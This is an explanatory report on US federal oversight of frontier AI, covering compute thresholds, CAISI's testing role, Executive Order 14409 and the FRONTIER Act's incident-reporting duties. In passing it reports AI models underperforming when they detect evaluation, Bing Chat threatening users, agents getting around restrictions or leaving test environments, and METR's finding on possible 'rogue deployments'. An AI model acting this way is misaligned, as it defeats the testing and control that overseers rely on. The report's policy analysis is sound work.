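# Federal Reporting Channels and Technical Staff for Assessing Frontier AI

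## What does it mean to base AI policy on evidence?

Evidence-based policy means choosing laws and programs according to the best available knowledge of a problem and of what would reduce it. The United States has a statute for this, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, and some fields have fairly settled ways of weighing evidence. In medicine, officials often give most weight to randomized trials. Artificial intelligence has no equivalent yet. The science of testing AI systems is young, the systems change faster than legislatures work, and the companies that build the most capable ones hold most of the information about them. Several bills in the 2025–2026 Congress would require those companies to report to the federal government. The bills are part of a disagreement over whether a government should gather evidence before making rules or needs some rules to get the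 evidence at all.

### Frontier models, thresholds and evaluations

The bills concern foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on broad data and can do many kinds of work, from writing software to analyzing images. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave eight examples from March 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have since overtaken all eight, so a law that listed models by name would soon be out of date.

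Legislators therefore tend to use a compute threshold, so that legal duties begin once the computation used to train a model passes a fixed amount. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens thus needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

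Training computation is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, and the relation is getting weaker. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, note that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A threshold on training computation doesn't count that additional computation. Bommasani and colleagues still regard thresholds as necessary, and advise lawmakers to let officials replace the metric as well as change the threshold's value.

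An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations resemble exams. In one that Bommasani and colleagues cite, o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. In others, testers give a model a long task on a computer and watch what it does, or try to get it to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

### From a draft to a funded program

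Members of Congress often circulate a discussion draft for comment before they formally introduce a bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and asked companies, researchers and the public for their views (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). On July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same work.

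After a bill is introduced, it goes to committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry lists the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. At a session called a markup, committee members can amend a bill's text in response to recent events. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a September markup and new language on containing AI systems, after a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

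Many bills never leave committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had left committee and none had reached the House floor. A bill that reaches the floor must still pass both chambers and then get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as an opening for light rules because the administration says it prefers them. Bills not enacted when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors must start again.

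A law that authorizes a program permits spending on it, often up to a stated sum, but doesn't provide the money. Congress normally does that in separate annual appropriations acts. A law can therefore require companies to send reports to an office that has no budget to hire people who can understand them.

### What developers know first

Even if the office has its budget, it will know far less than the developer about whether a new model is dangerous. The developer's staff know what data went into the model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security and trade secrets. The leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than any the public can use.

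The gap is widest for those unreleased models. Companies use them to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Once a model is on the market, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals look for faults, so information gets out whether or not its maker likes it. None of that happens with a model that only employees can use, and a regulator may not know that it exists.

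Failed safeguards and near misses go unreported in much the same way. If an engineer notices that an AI agent has got around a restriction and shuts it down in time, there is no victim or lawsuit, and at most a note in the company's files. The company has a reason to avoid writing even that note. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes ordinary legal advice that warns firms against putting hazards in writing, because an opposing lawyer may one day read the document to a jury. Companies can also keep the explanation for a public failure private. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing, threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the product but, according to the paper, never published a report on what had gone wrong.

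Kwon and Casper describe the resulting problem as circular: "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel." Nobody can request test results for a model they don't know exists. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping inspectors on site, and drug regulators by requiring trial protocols before trials start. Frontier AI rules have mostly imposed duties at release, when outsiders begin to learn about the model anyway.

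### Four sources of evidence

Officials who want to close the gap can draw on developer disclosures, incident reports, the government's own tests and outside research.

Developers' disclosures take the fewest resources to obtain of these and can be valuable. Much of the evidence that made biological misuse look more serious in 2025 came from developers. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

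But companies choose what to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 developers on how much they make public, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41. The comparison is rough because the 2025 index used different criteria and included new companies. Still, Meta's score dropped 29 points and OpenAI's 14, and IBM's score of 95 shows that the standard was achievable. Companies generally published evaluation results, but without enough detail on method for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model could solve the questions or had memorized the answers.

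A legal duty to report would reduce the cherry-picking but would not improve the reasoning in the reports. METR (2026), a research group that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI, reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating AI research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence of the overall risk. An official without the staff to do that kind of review would have had only the conclusion to go on. It is also unsettled what a law should require. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a list because existing guidance leaves the specifics open.

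Incident reports can cover problems that no tester thought of. Daniel Ho of Stanford, in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, calls testing before release important but "not enough", and wants lawmakers to pair it with reports of adverse events. Such reports don't show how common a problem is, because they don't include the total number of uses. Fifty cases of an agent deleting someone's files would be a much higher rate among ten thousand uses than among ten billion. A company that looks harder will also find more incidents, so a rising count may reflect better detection. Press coverage has similar faults, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats it only as an early warning. For the worst harms, a report of the harm comes too late to prevent it, so the useful reports are of near misses, which only the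 developer can file.

When the government runs its own tests, officials can choose the question, test rival companies' models in the same way, and use classified knowledge that a company lacks. In the United States, CAISI, a small center in the Commerce Department, does this testing. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but a failure may mean that it can't, that the testers had too little time or asked in the wrong way, or that the model held back. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models did worse under evaluation than in other settings, and write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

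Test scores can also miss harms that only show up in conversation with people. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored similarly on benchmarks to the more reliable versions.

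Outside researchers can be blunter about a product than the company that makes it, and they often have skills that an agency lacks. But they need a company's permission to study its internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without people knowing. This finding is of obvious interest to a government, and it depended on four companies agreeing to give access. Readers also can't always check such work. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers saw the whole text, but the public version had redactions.

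### Should rules wait for harm?

Some argue that new rules should wait until someone has shown a harm, or at least measured an added risk. Much of this argument comes from the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Casper and colleagues collect the following statements. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach grounded in empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand the *marginal* risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan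 and Sayash Kapoor argue that putting a probability on catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate it.

This argument has considerable merit. A restriction based on a wrong guess can deprive people of real benefits, and it may be hard to repeal once an agency and an industry have grown up around it. Asking for evidence of marginal risk is also sensible, because a rule aimed at the model won't help much if a search engine gives the same dangerous answer.

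But the argument holds only if evidence emerges without anyone looking for it. It mostly does for scams and fake images, because victims complain. But companies hold the measurements of how useful a model is to someone building a pathogen, or how agents behave inside an AI laboratory. Finding the marginal risk requires access to test the model, and preferably also a version without its safeguards. The argument also holds only if harm comes gradually enough for people to learn from small, early incidents. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had nine successful launches before the tenth killed its crew. Anyone judging by the flight record would have grown more confident after each successful launch.

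Casper and colleagues base their own argument on a distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is process. They grant that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because the less a government understands, the more it needs the registrations, risk assessments and incident reports that such rules produce. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI institute.

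They apply the same reasoning to compute thresholds. A threshold is a poor basis for banning a model, but when it only triggers registration, a mistake means some paperwork for a company, a downside they call "practically negligible".

That seems right for registration, but it's less clear for the heavier items on the list. A duty to have an independent assessor examine every frontier model is formally a process rule, but it would delay every release if developers had to wait for the assessment and only a handful of people were qualified to do it. Detailed files on unreleased models and their security would be a target for theft and would need protection. Casper and colleagues answer the worry that reporting leads to heavier regulation by saying it would do so only if the information persuaded people. That's a fair reply, but companies can foresee this too, and will have lawyers vet their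 reports.

Casper and colleagues also draw a parallel with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which for decades called for more research to delay regulation. This history shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, which is some reason to consider who is making the demand, but it gives no reason to think that a given risk from AI is large.

The California report takes a position between the two. Newsom requested it in the month of his veto, and it neither endorses nor opposes any bill. It accepts Casado's standard and tells policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from that standard. Because the evidence on marginal risk is inconclusive, the report argues, policy should produce more of it through public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of adverse events. It sums up this approach as "trust but verify". The report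 also counts comparison with past cases, modeling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, not just harm that has already happened. It notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage.

The nuclear example is weaker than it looks because physicists had a theory that predicted the explosion, while the science of AI evaluation is immature by the report's own account. Some experts think societal-scale harm is decades away, and others think it could come within months. So the report broadens what counts as evidence without settling how much of it would justify a restriction. Lawmakers could partly remedy this by deciding in advance which finding would trigger which response, as they sometimes do in fiscal and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether a finding will ever come could then still agree on how to respond if it does.

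The two sides disagree less about reporting than their rhetoric suggests. Seventeen researchers called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy in a 2024 article. Casper and colleagues, who criticize that article at length, accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a particular reporting duty is light enough to count as a way of gathering evidence.

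Even a light reporting duty accomplishes little unless the government can receive, check and act on the information. To receive it, the government needs a legal right to the information and a secure place for companies to send it, and this has to cover models that companies have not released. To check it, the government needs staff who can rerun a test or recognize when a survey proves nothing. Otherwise, it has only the developer's opinion of its own product. Even a well-tested warning may go unanswered unless an official has the authority to respond and the government has some idea beforehand of what would call for a response.

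## Who tests frontier models for the US government now?

CAISI tests models that companies agree to hand over. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so a commerce secretary can rename it or change its work without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, an executive order gave the more powerful National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects military networks, the job of deciding when a model is good enough at hacking to need special handling.

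### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department set up the center in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's staff do measurement work and help write voluntary standards. They aren't regulators, so a company could show the institute an unreleased model without much fear of a penalty, but the institute couldn't require companies to show it anything.

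OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024. The center has also worked with UK AISI, the British government's institute, almost from the start. NIST's news about the center includes their joint test of a model before its release.

The institute came under threat soon after President Donald Trump took office in January 2025. In February, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in mass firings of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weak job protection. The institute was little more than a year old, and most of its staff were probationary. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris, to which the institute's employees were not invited, that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy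 and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive.

The mass firing had not reached the institute by early March. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed this to objections from Congress, support in the tech industry and the staff's technical skills. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, mentions departures but doesn't give a number or a date.

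The industry has supported federal testing. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement with the institute by March 2025, while his cost-cutting team, DOGE, was threatening the institute's staff. OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the center more money and backing. Companies have some reason to want a competent federal tester that can't punish them, since its work may reassure customers and prevent stricter rules. Their support helps the center, but it comes from the companies whose products the center examines.

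In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The headline of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI.

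The center has kept its testing role through both name changes. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists among its tasks making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples don't include loss of control over an AI system, though CAISI has since worked on that too.

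Other duties on the page fit less well with testing. CAISI is supposed to look for backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' systems, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help secure US dominance of international standards. It can still test an American model honestly, but it would be awkward for CAISI to publish a damaging result about an American product while arguing to other governments that the product needs no new rules.

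### New agreements and a missing director

In April 2026, Anthropic was letting only about 40 organizations use its new model, Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic had declined the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos anyway.

That month, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then dropped him within days. Mitchell reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring paperwork, whereas ABC News described him as hired and then fired. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. His time at Anthropic is an obvious possible reason, but Mitchell's sources did not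 say it was the reason.

The department chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had managed a large research program as head of the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. Axios called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

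The agreements cover evaluations before release, and they seem to give CAISI access that ordinary customers don't get. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with American models whose safeguards had been switched off. The public versions of those American models have the safeguards on. Testers need them off to measure the most a model can do, because when a model refuses a hacking task, they learn little about whether it could complete it.

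The arrangement depends on each company's continued consent. A developer that disliked a finding could make the next round of tests slower or narrower, and CAISI would have no legal power to stop it. The agreements also don't cover every developer. Meta, for example, was not among the five companies that Axios named in May. The government can change the terms too, as it did when it renegotiated the first two agreements.

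CAISI has a second, smaller source of leverage in federal purchasing. It has an understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to help evaluate AI systems the government is considering for USAi, a federal AI service. A company that wants to sell to agencies has a commercial reason to cooperate, but this gives CAISI no leverage over a model the company never offers for sale.

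Fall resigned in July, after about three months. His departure left the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, stepped in to fill the role (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and was still doing both jobs in early November. The timing was bad for CAISI because other agencies were then designing a new federal framework for testing frontier models.

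### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of its provisions concern cybersecurity, directing agencies to defend their own systems, prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools. Section 3 covers frontier models and gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build two things.

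One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

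The order divides this work among several agencies and White House offices:

| Agency or official | Building the process and framework | Setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Department | Joint lead | No stated part |
| NSA, on behalf of the Pentagon | Joint lead | Its director decides |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), on behalf of Homeland Security | Joint lead | Its director advises |
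| National Cyber Director, a White House official | Adviser | Adviser |
| President's assistant for science and technology | Adviser | Adviser |
| Commerce Department, through NIST's director | Adviser | No stated part |

CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has only an advisory role in the framework, although Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access* listed NIST among the agencies that would build the classified benchmark. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that CAISI does play a role in the administration's testing framework. But that role depends on other agencies' decisions, and the order would not stop them from reducing it.

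The Treasury is at the top of the list even though it has no laboratory for testing AI. The order also puts it in charge of forming a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Banks are among the most likely targets of an AI-assisted attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's personal standing probably matters as well. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that he does not directly oversee AI testing but was the contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic. An unnamed source told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators trusted him as "a sober actor".

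The order sets a maximum of 30 days for government review, so a three-day review would satisfy the text. The review period comes before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Accounts of the order often leave out these details and describe a 30-day review before release, which is roughly right. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks and software firms on March 1 and to everyone on April 15, the government would get access before March 1, and could get it as early as January 30. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware, but Trump backed away from it in May.

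Automated tests of hacking skill can run within 30 days, especially if the agency has built them in advance. Experiments with human participants, or an investigation of odd behavior that appears on day 25, may not fit. The order does not require delaying a release if testers find something serious, and it expressly rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

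A company can calculate whether a model will cross the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold before training ends, but nobody knows whether a model crosses the order's threshold until someone tests it. A developer that never asks for a test could have a model far above that threshold without the NSA knowing. Kwon and Casper's circular problem therefore remains, but it is milder because companies on good terms with the government may ask for tests out of self-interest.

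The threshold also covers only cyber capability. A model would not count as a covered frontier model because it gave a novice dangerous help with a pathogen. CAISI's duties include biological and chemical risks, so it may still test for them under its agreements, but those tests don't trigger any of the order's procedures.

The administration finalized the framework in August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not publicly released it. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process, for good reason. Attackers could learn from a published test which abilities the government fears, and developers could train their models specifically for it. But the order doesn't call for secrecy about the framework itself. Without its text, outsiders couldn't tell which companies had joined, how CAISI and the NSA divided the testing, or what officials planned to do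 with a worrying result.

### The pause in public reports

Also in June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of the work the public sees. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

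ABC News went too far in November when it wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 17, nine days after CAISI finished the work. The joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed on July 23. NIST's list also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August, and guidance documents from October and November.

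All three of those models are Chinese. The list has shown no assessment of an American model since June. The reports do use American models to measure how far behind the Chinese ones are, but this provides only incidental information about the American models. For example, NIST judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

Confidentiality could explain the pattern. The Chinese models were already on the market, and nobody had shared them with CAISI in confidence. American developers hand over unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards off, and the June order calls for nondisclosure rules to protect them. If CAISI was still negotiating those rules, it might sensibly have held back its reports until it was clear what could be published.

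This explanation has weaknesses, though. The US and British institutes publicized a test of an unreleased model under the earlier agreements, so confidentiality does not rule out all disclosure. It also does not prevent an agency from publishing a short summary after a model's release, when the model's existence is no longer secret. And if testing news paused because officials were still implementing the order, that reason became less convincing once they had finalized the framework in August.

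The pause may have removed fewer reports on American models than the news coverage implied. CAISI's listed model assessments before June were also mostly about Chinese systems, including DeepSeek's models in 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The public mainly lost the prospect of more reports on American models. CAISI had just arranged to test the models of five leading American companies before release, and regular reports would have let the public and Congress compare the companies' claims with a government test. Members of Congress can now make that comparison only where they can get a private briefing.

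Secrecy can also let mistakes persist in CAISI's own tests. Outside researchers can find problems in a published test, such as questions that a model has memorized or a time limit that is too short. If only a few agencies see the results, these errors may last longer. It is reasonable to keep some details secret, particularly instructions that would help an attacker, but CAISI can still publish an outline of its methods and main results, as the Kimi K3 report did.

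### Who tests first, Washington or London?

In September 2026, US officials asked that American agencies test models before UK AISI does. Until then, the two governments' testers had often worked together. They had reported jointly on Kimi K3 two months earlier, and had tested an unreleased model together when both institutes were new.

The June order gives the federal government access before "other trusted partners", which already suggested American priority, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. UK AISI could count as a trusted partner and get access after the US government, or a developer could give it access under a separate agreement. Because the framework is voluntary, the order doesn't prevent a company from sending a model to both governments on the same day.

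The US government has a reasonable argument for testing models before its allies do. If an American company has built a model that can break into American power companies or military networks, the government has a strong interest in knowing first, and the NSA may want to check the model against flaws that it cannot discuss with the British. A fixed testing order would also spare developers from deciding which government to favor.

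But testing in sequence takes longer than testing side by side. A developer probably won't delay a launch by a month for a second government's tests, so UK AISI could be left with a few days. That would be a poor use of expertise, since UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year. The developer would also lose an early second opinion. When two teams test the same model independently, they can spot differences in their results, which may come from a fault in one team's method.

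Joint testing would keep much of this benefit. The NSA could run its classified tests alone while CAISI and UK AISI shared the unclassified ones, as they did for Kimi K3. Whether US officials would accept this depends partly on whether they want priority for security reasons or for leverage over the companies and the British.

### Closer to the White House

CAISI's chain of command also became harder to follow in the fall. On October 12, Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In April, before Fall's resignation and the executive order, Lutnick had apparently invited the two men to help manage CAISI, so the plan would extend an existing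 arrangement.

In ABC News' somewhat different November story, two former officials said CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report *informally* to a White House office. This might be a first step in the plan or a substitute for it. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

By then Trump had also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Trump had also asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. Raman was the acting director, Kratsios and Cairncross were involved in management, Clayton coordinated the wider effort, and the NSA's director controlled the threshold for covered models.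 If CAISI's testers found something alarming, it would not be obvious which of them had to act.

Explaining the move, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. Some outsiders agree that this could help the center by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some force, because a junior office three levels down in Commerce may produce an excellent report that no one with authority reads, and a dangerous model could be in use before the report gets through the normal channels.

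Critics worry that political appointees will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the AP that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in these jobs. The critics have no known case of a changed result, but they worry that outsiders would be unlikely to notice one because they don't have the original findings to compare with what the White House says.

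The two positions are compatible. Officials need to hear about serious findings quickly, which requires a direct line to the White House but not power over the wording of test reports. The present arrangement provides no public assurance that the direct line comes without that power, and the pause in reports on American models makes the critics' suspicion hard to check. CAISI had little protection in Commerce either, since it had no statutory independence there and Lutnick could change its mission with an announcement.

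CAISI has continued to produce guidance. On November 24, it asked for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring uplift, the extra ability people get from an AI system. The comment period runs until February 22, 2027. Good methods for measuring uplift would help officials assess the marginal risk that Casado wanted lawmakers to understand first.

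*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), an October document from NIST, NSA and CISA, deals more directly with reporting. It recommends ten practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and in doing so gets past limits that its operator set. The definition would cover an agent that leaves its test environment on its own to finish a task, but not one that follows a hacker's orders.

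The ten practices start with technical controls and trained staff, then cover monitoring, keeping evidence, shutting the agent down and checking containment before work resumes. The ninth is to notify the government. This is an official request for the kind of incident report that companies have reasons to avoid writing, but all ten practices are voluntary, so a company can choose not to notify anyone without breaking any rule in the document.

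## What would developers have to report under the FRONTIER Act?

The FRONTIER Act would make the ninth of those practices, notifying the government, a legal duty with a 72-hour deadline and daily fines. As introduced in the US House of Representatives, the bill would also require public reports, a yearly outside audit and regular summaries of the risks from models that only employees use. The bill doesn't mention CAISI and would send most of the confidential material to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint.

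### Three tiers of developer

A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a *very large* frontier developer, the figures are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

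A company has to meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent several billion dollars on training but had nothing to sell yet would stay in the bottom tier. It would have to report incidents, but it would not have to send the government regular summaries of the risks from its internal models. This gap is odd because a company without customers uses all of its models internally.

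It's also unclear whether a small firm becomes a frontier developer by modifying someone else's model. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. If a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a few hours, the total is over the threshold even though the startup did almost none of the computing.

The under secretary may raise any of these thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. The under secretary must review them every two years and consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers get the same capability from less computation and are normally a reason to lower a threshold. If someone trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The under secretary also couldn't replace computation with a better measure, although the California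 report advised lawmakers to allow this.

Some of the drafting needs repair. The definition of an affiliate covers only companies linked "through an intermediary", so read literally it excludes a subsidiary the developer owns directly. Several provisions also cite definitions by letter, although the bill numbers them. This is probably harmless, because each letter's position in the alphabet matches the number of the right definition (*l* is the twelfth letter, and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition).

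### What companies would publish and what they would send

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | Under secretary; state attorneys general who opt in |
| Report of imminent risk to life | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Law enforcement |
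| Frontier AI framework | Large and very large | Within a year of enactment, with a yearly review | The public |
| Compliance audit | Large and very large | Yearly | The public, under secretary, US attorney general and opted-in states |
| Registration | Large and very large | Yearly | Under secretary, who publishes a list of companies |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large and very large | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Under secretary; opted-in states |

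Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO, a private body with a government license, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

Most of these duties concern *catastrophic risk*. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each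 wouldn't qualify either, because no single one is large enough.

The transparency report resembles the "model cards" that many developers already publish. It covers matters such as languages, intended uses and restrictions, plus the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment the developer carried out under its framework. A company in the bottom tier doesn't need a framework, so it may have no assessment to report. Internal use doesn't trigger the report. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons may postpone publication, but it must send the report to the under secretary by the time of that release.

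In the framework, a developer would explain how it sets its own risk thresholds, tests models against them, protects model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The under secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements. The developer would then have to follow its framework, and failing to do so would violate federal law. It could still weaken the framework, provided it met the minimum requirements and published a justification within 30 days of any material change.

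The compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is any good. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the company may restrict note-taking and require the work to be done on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

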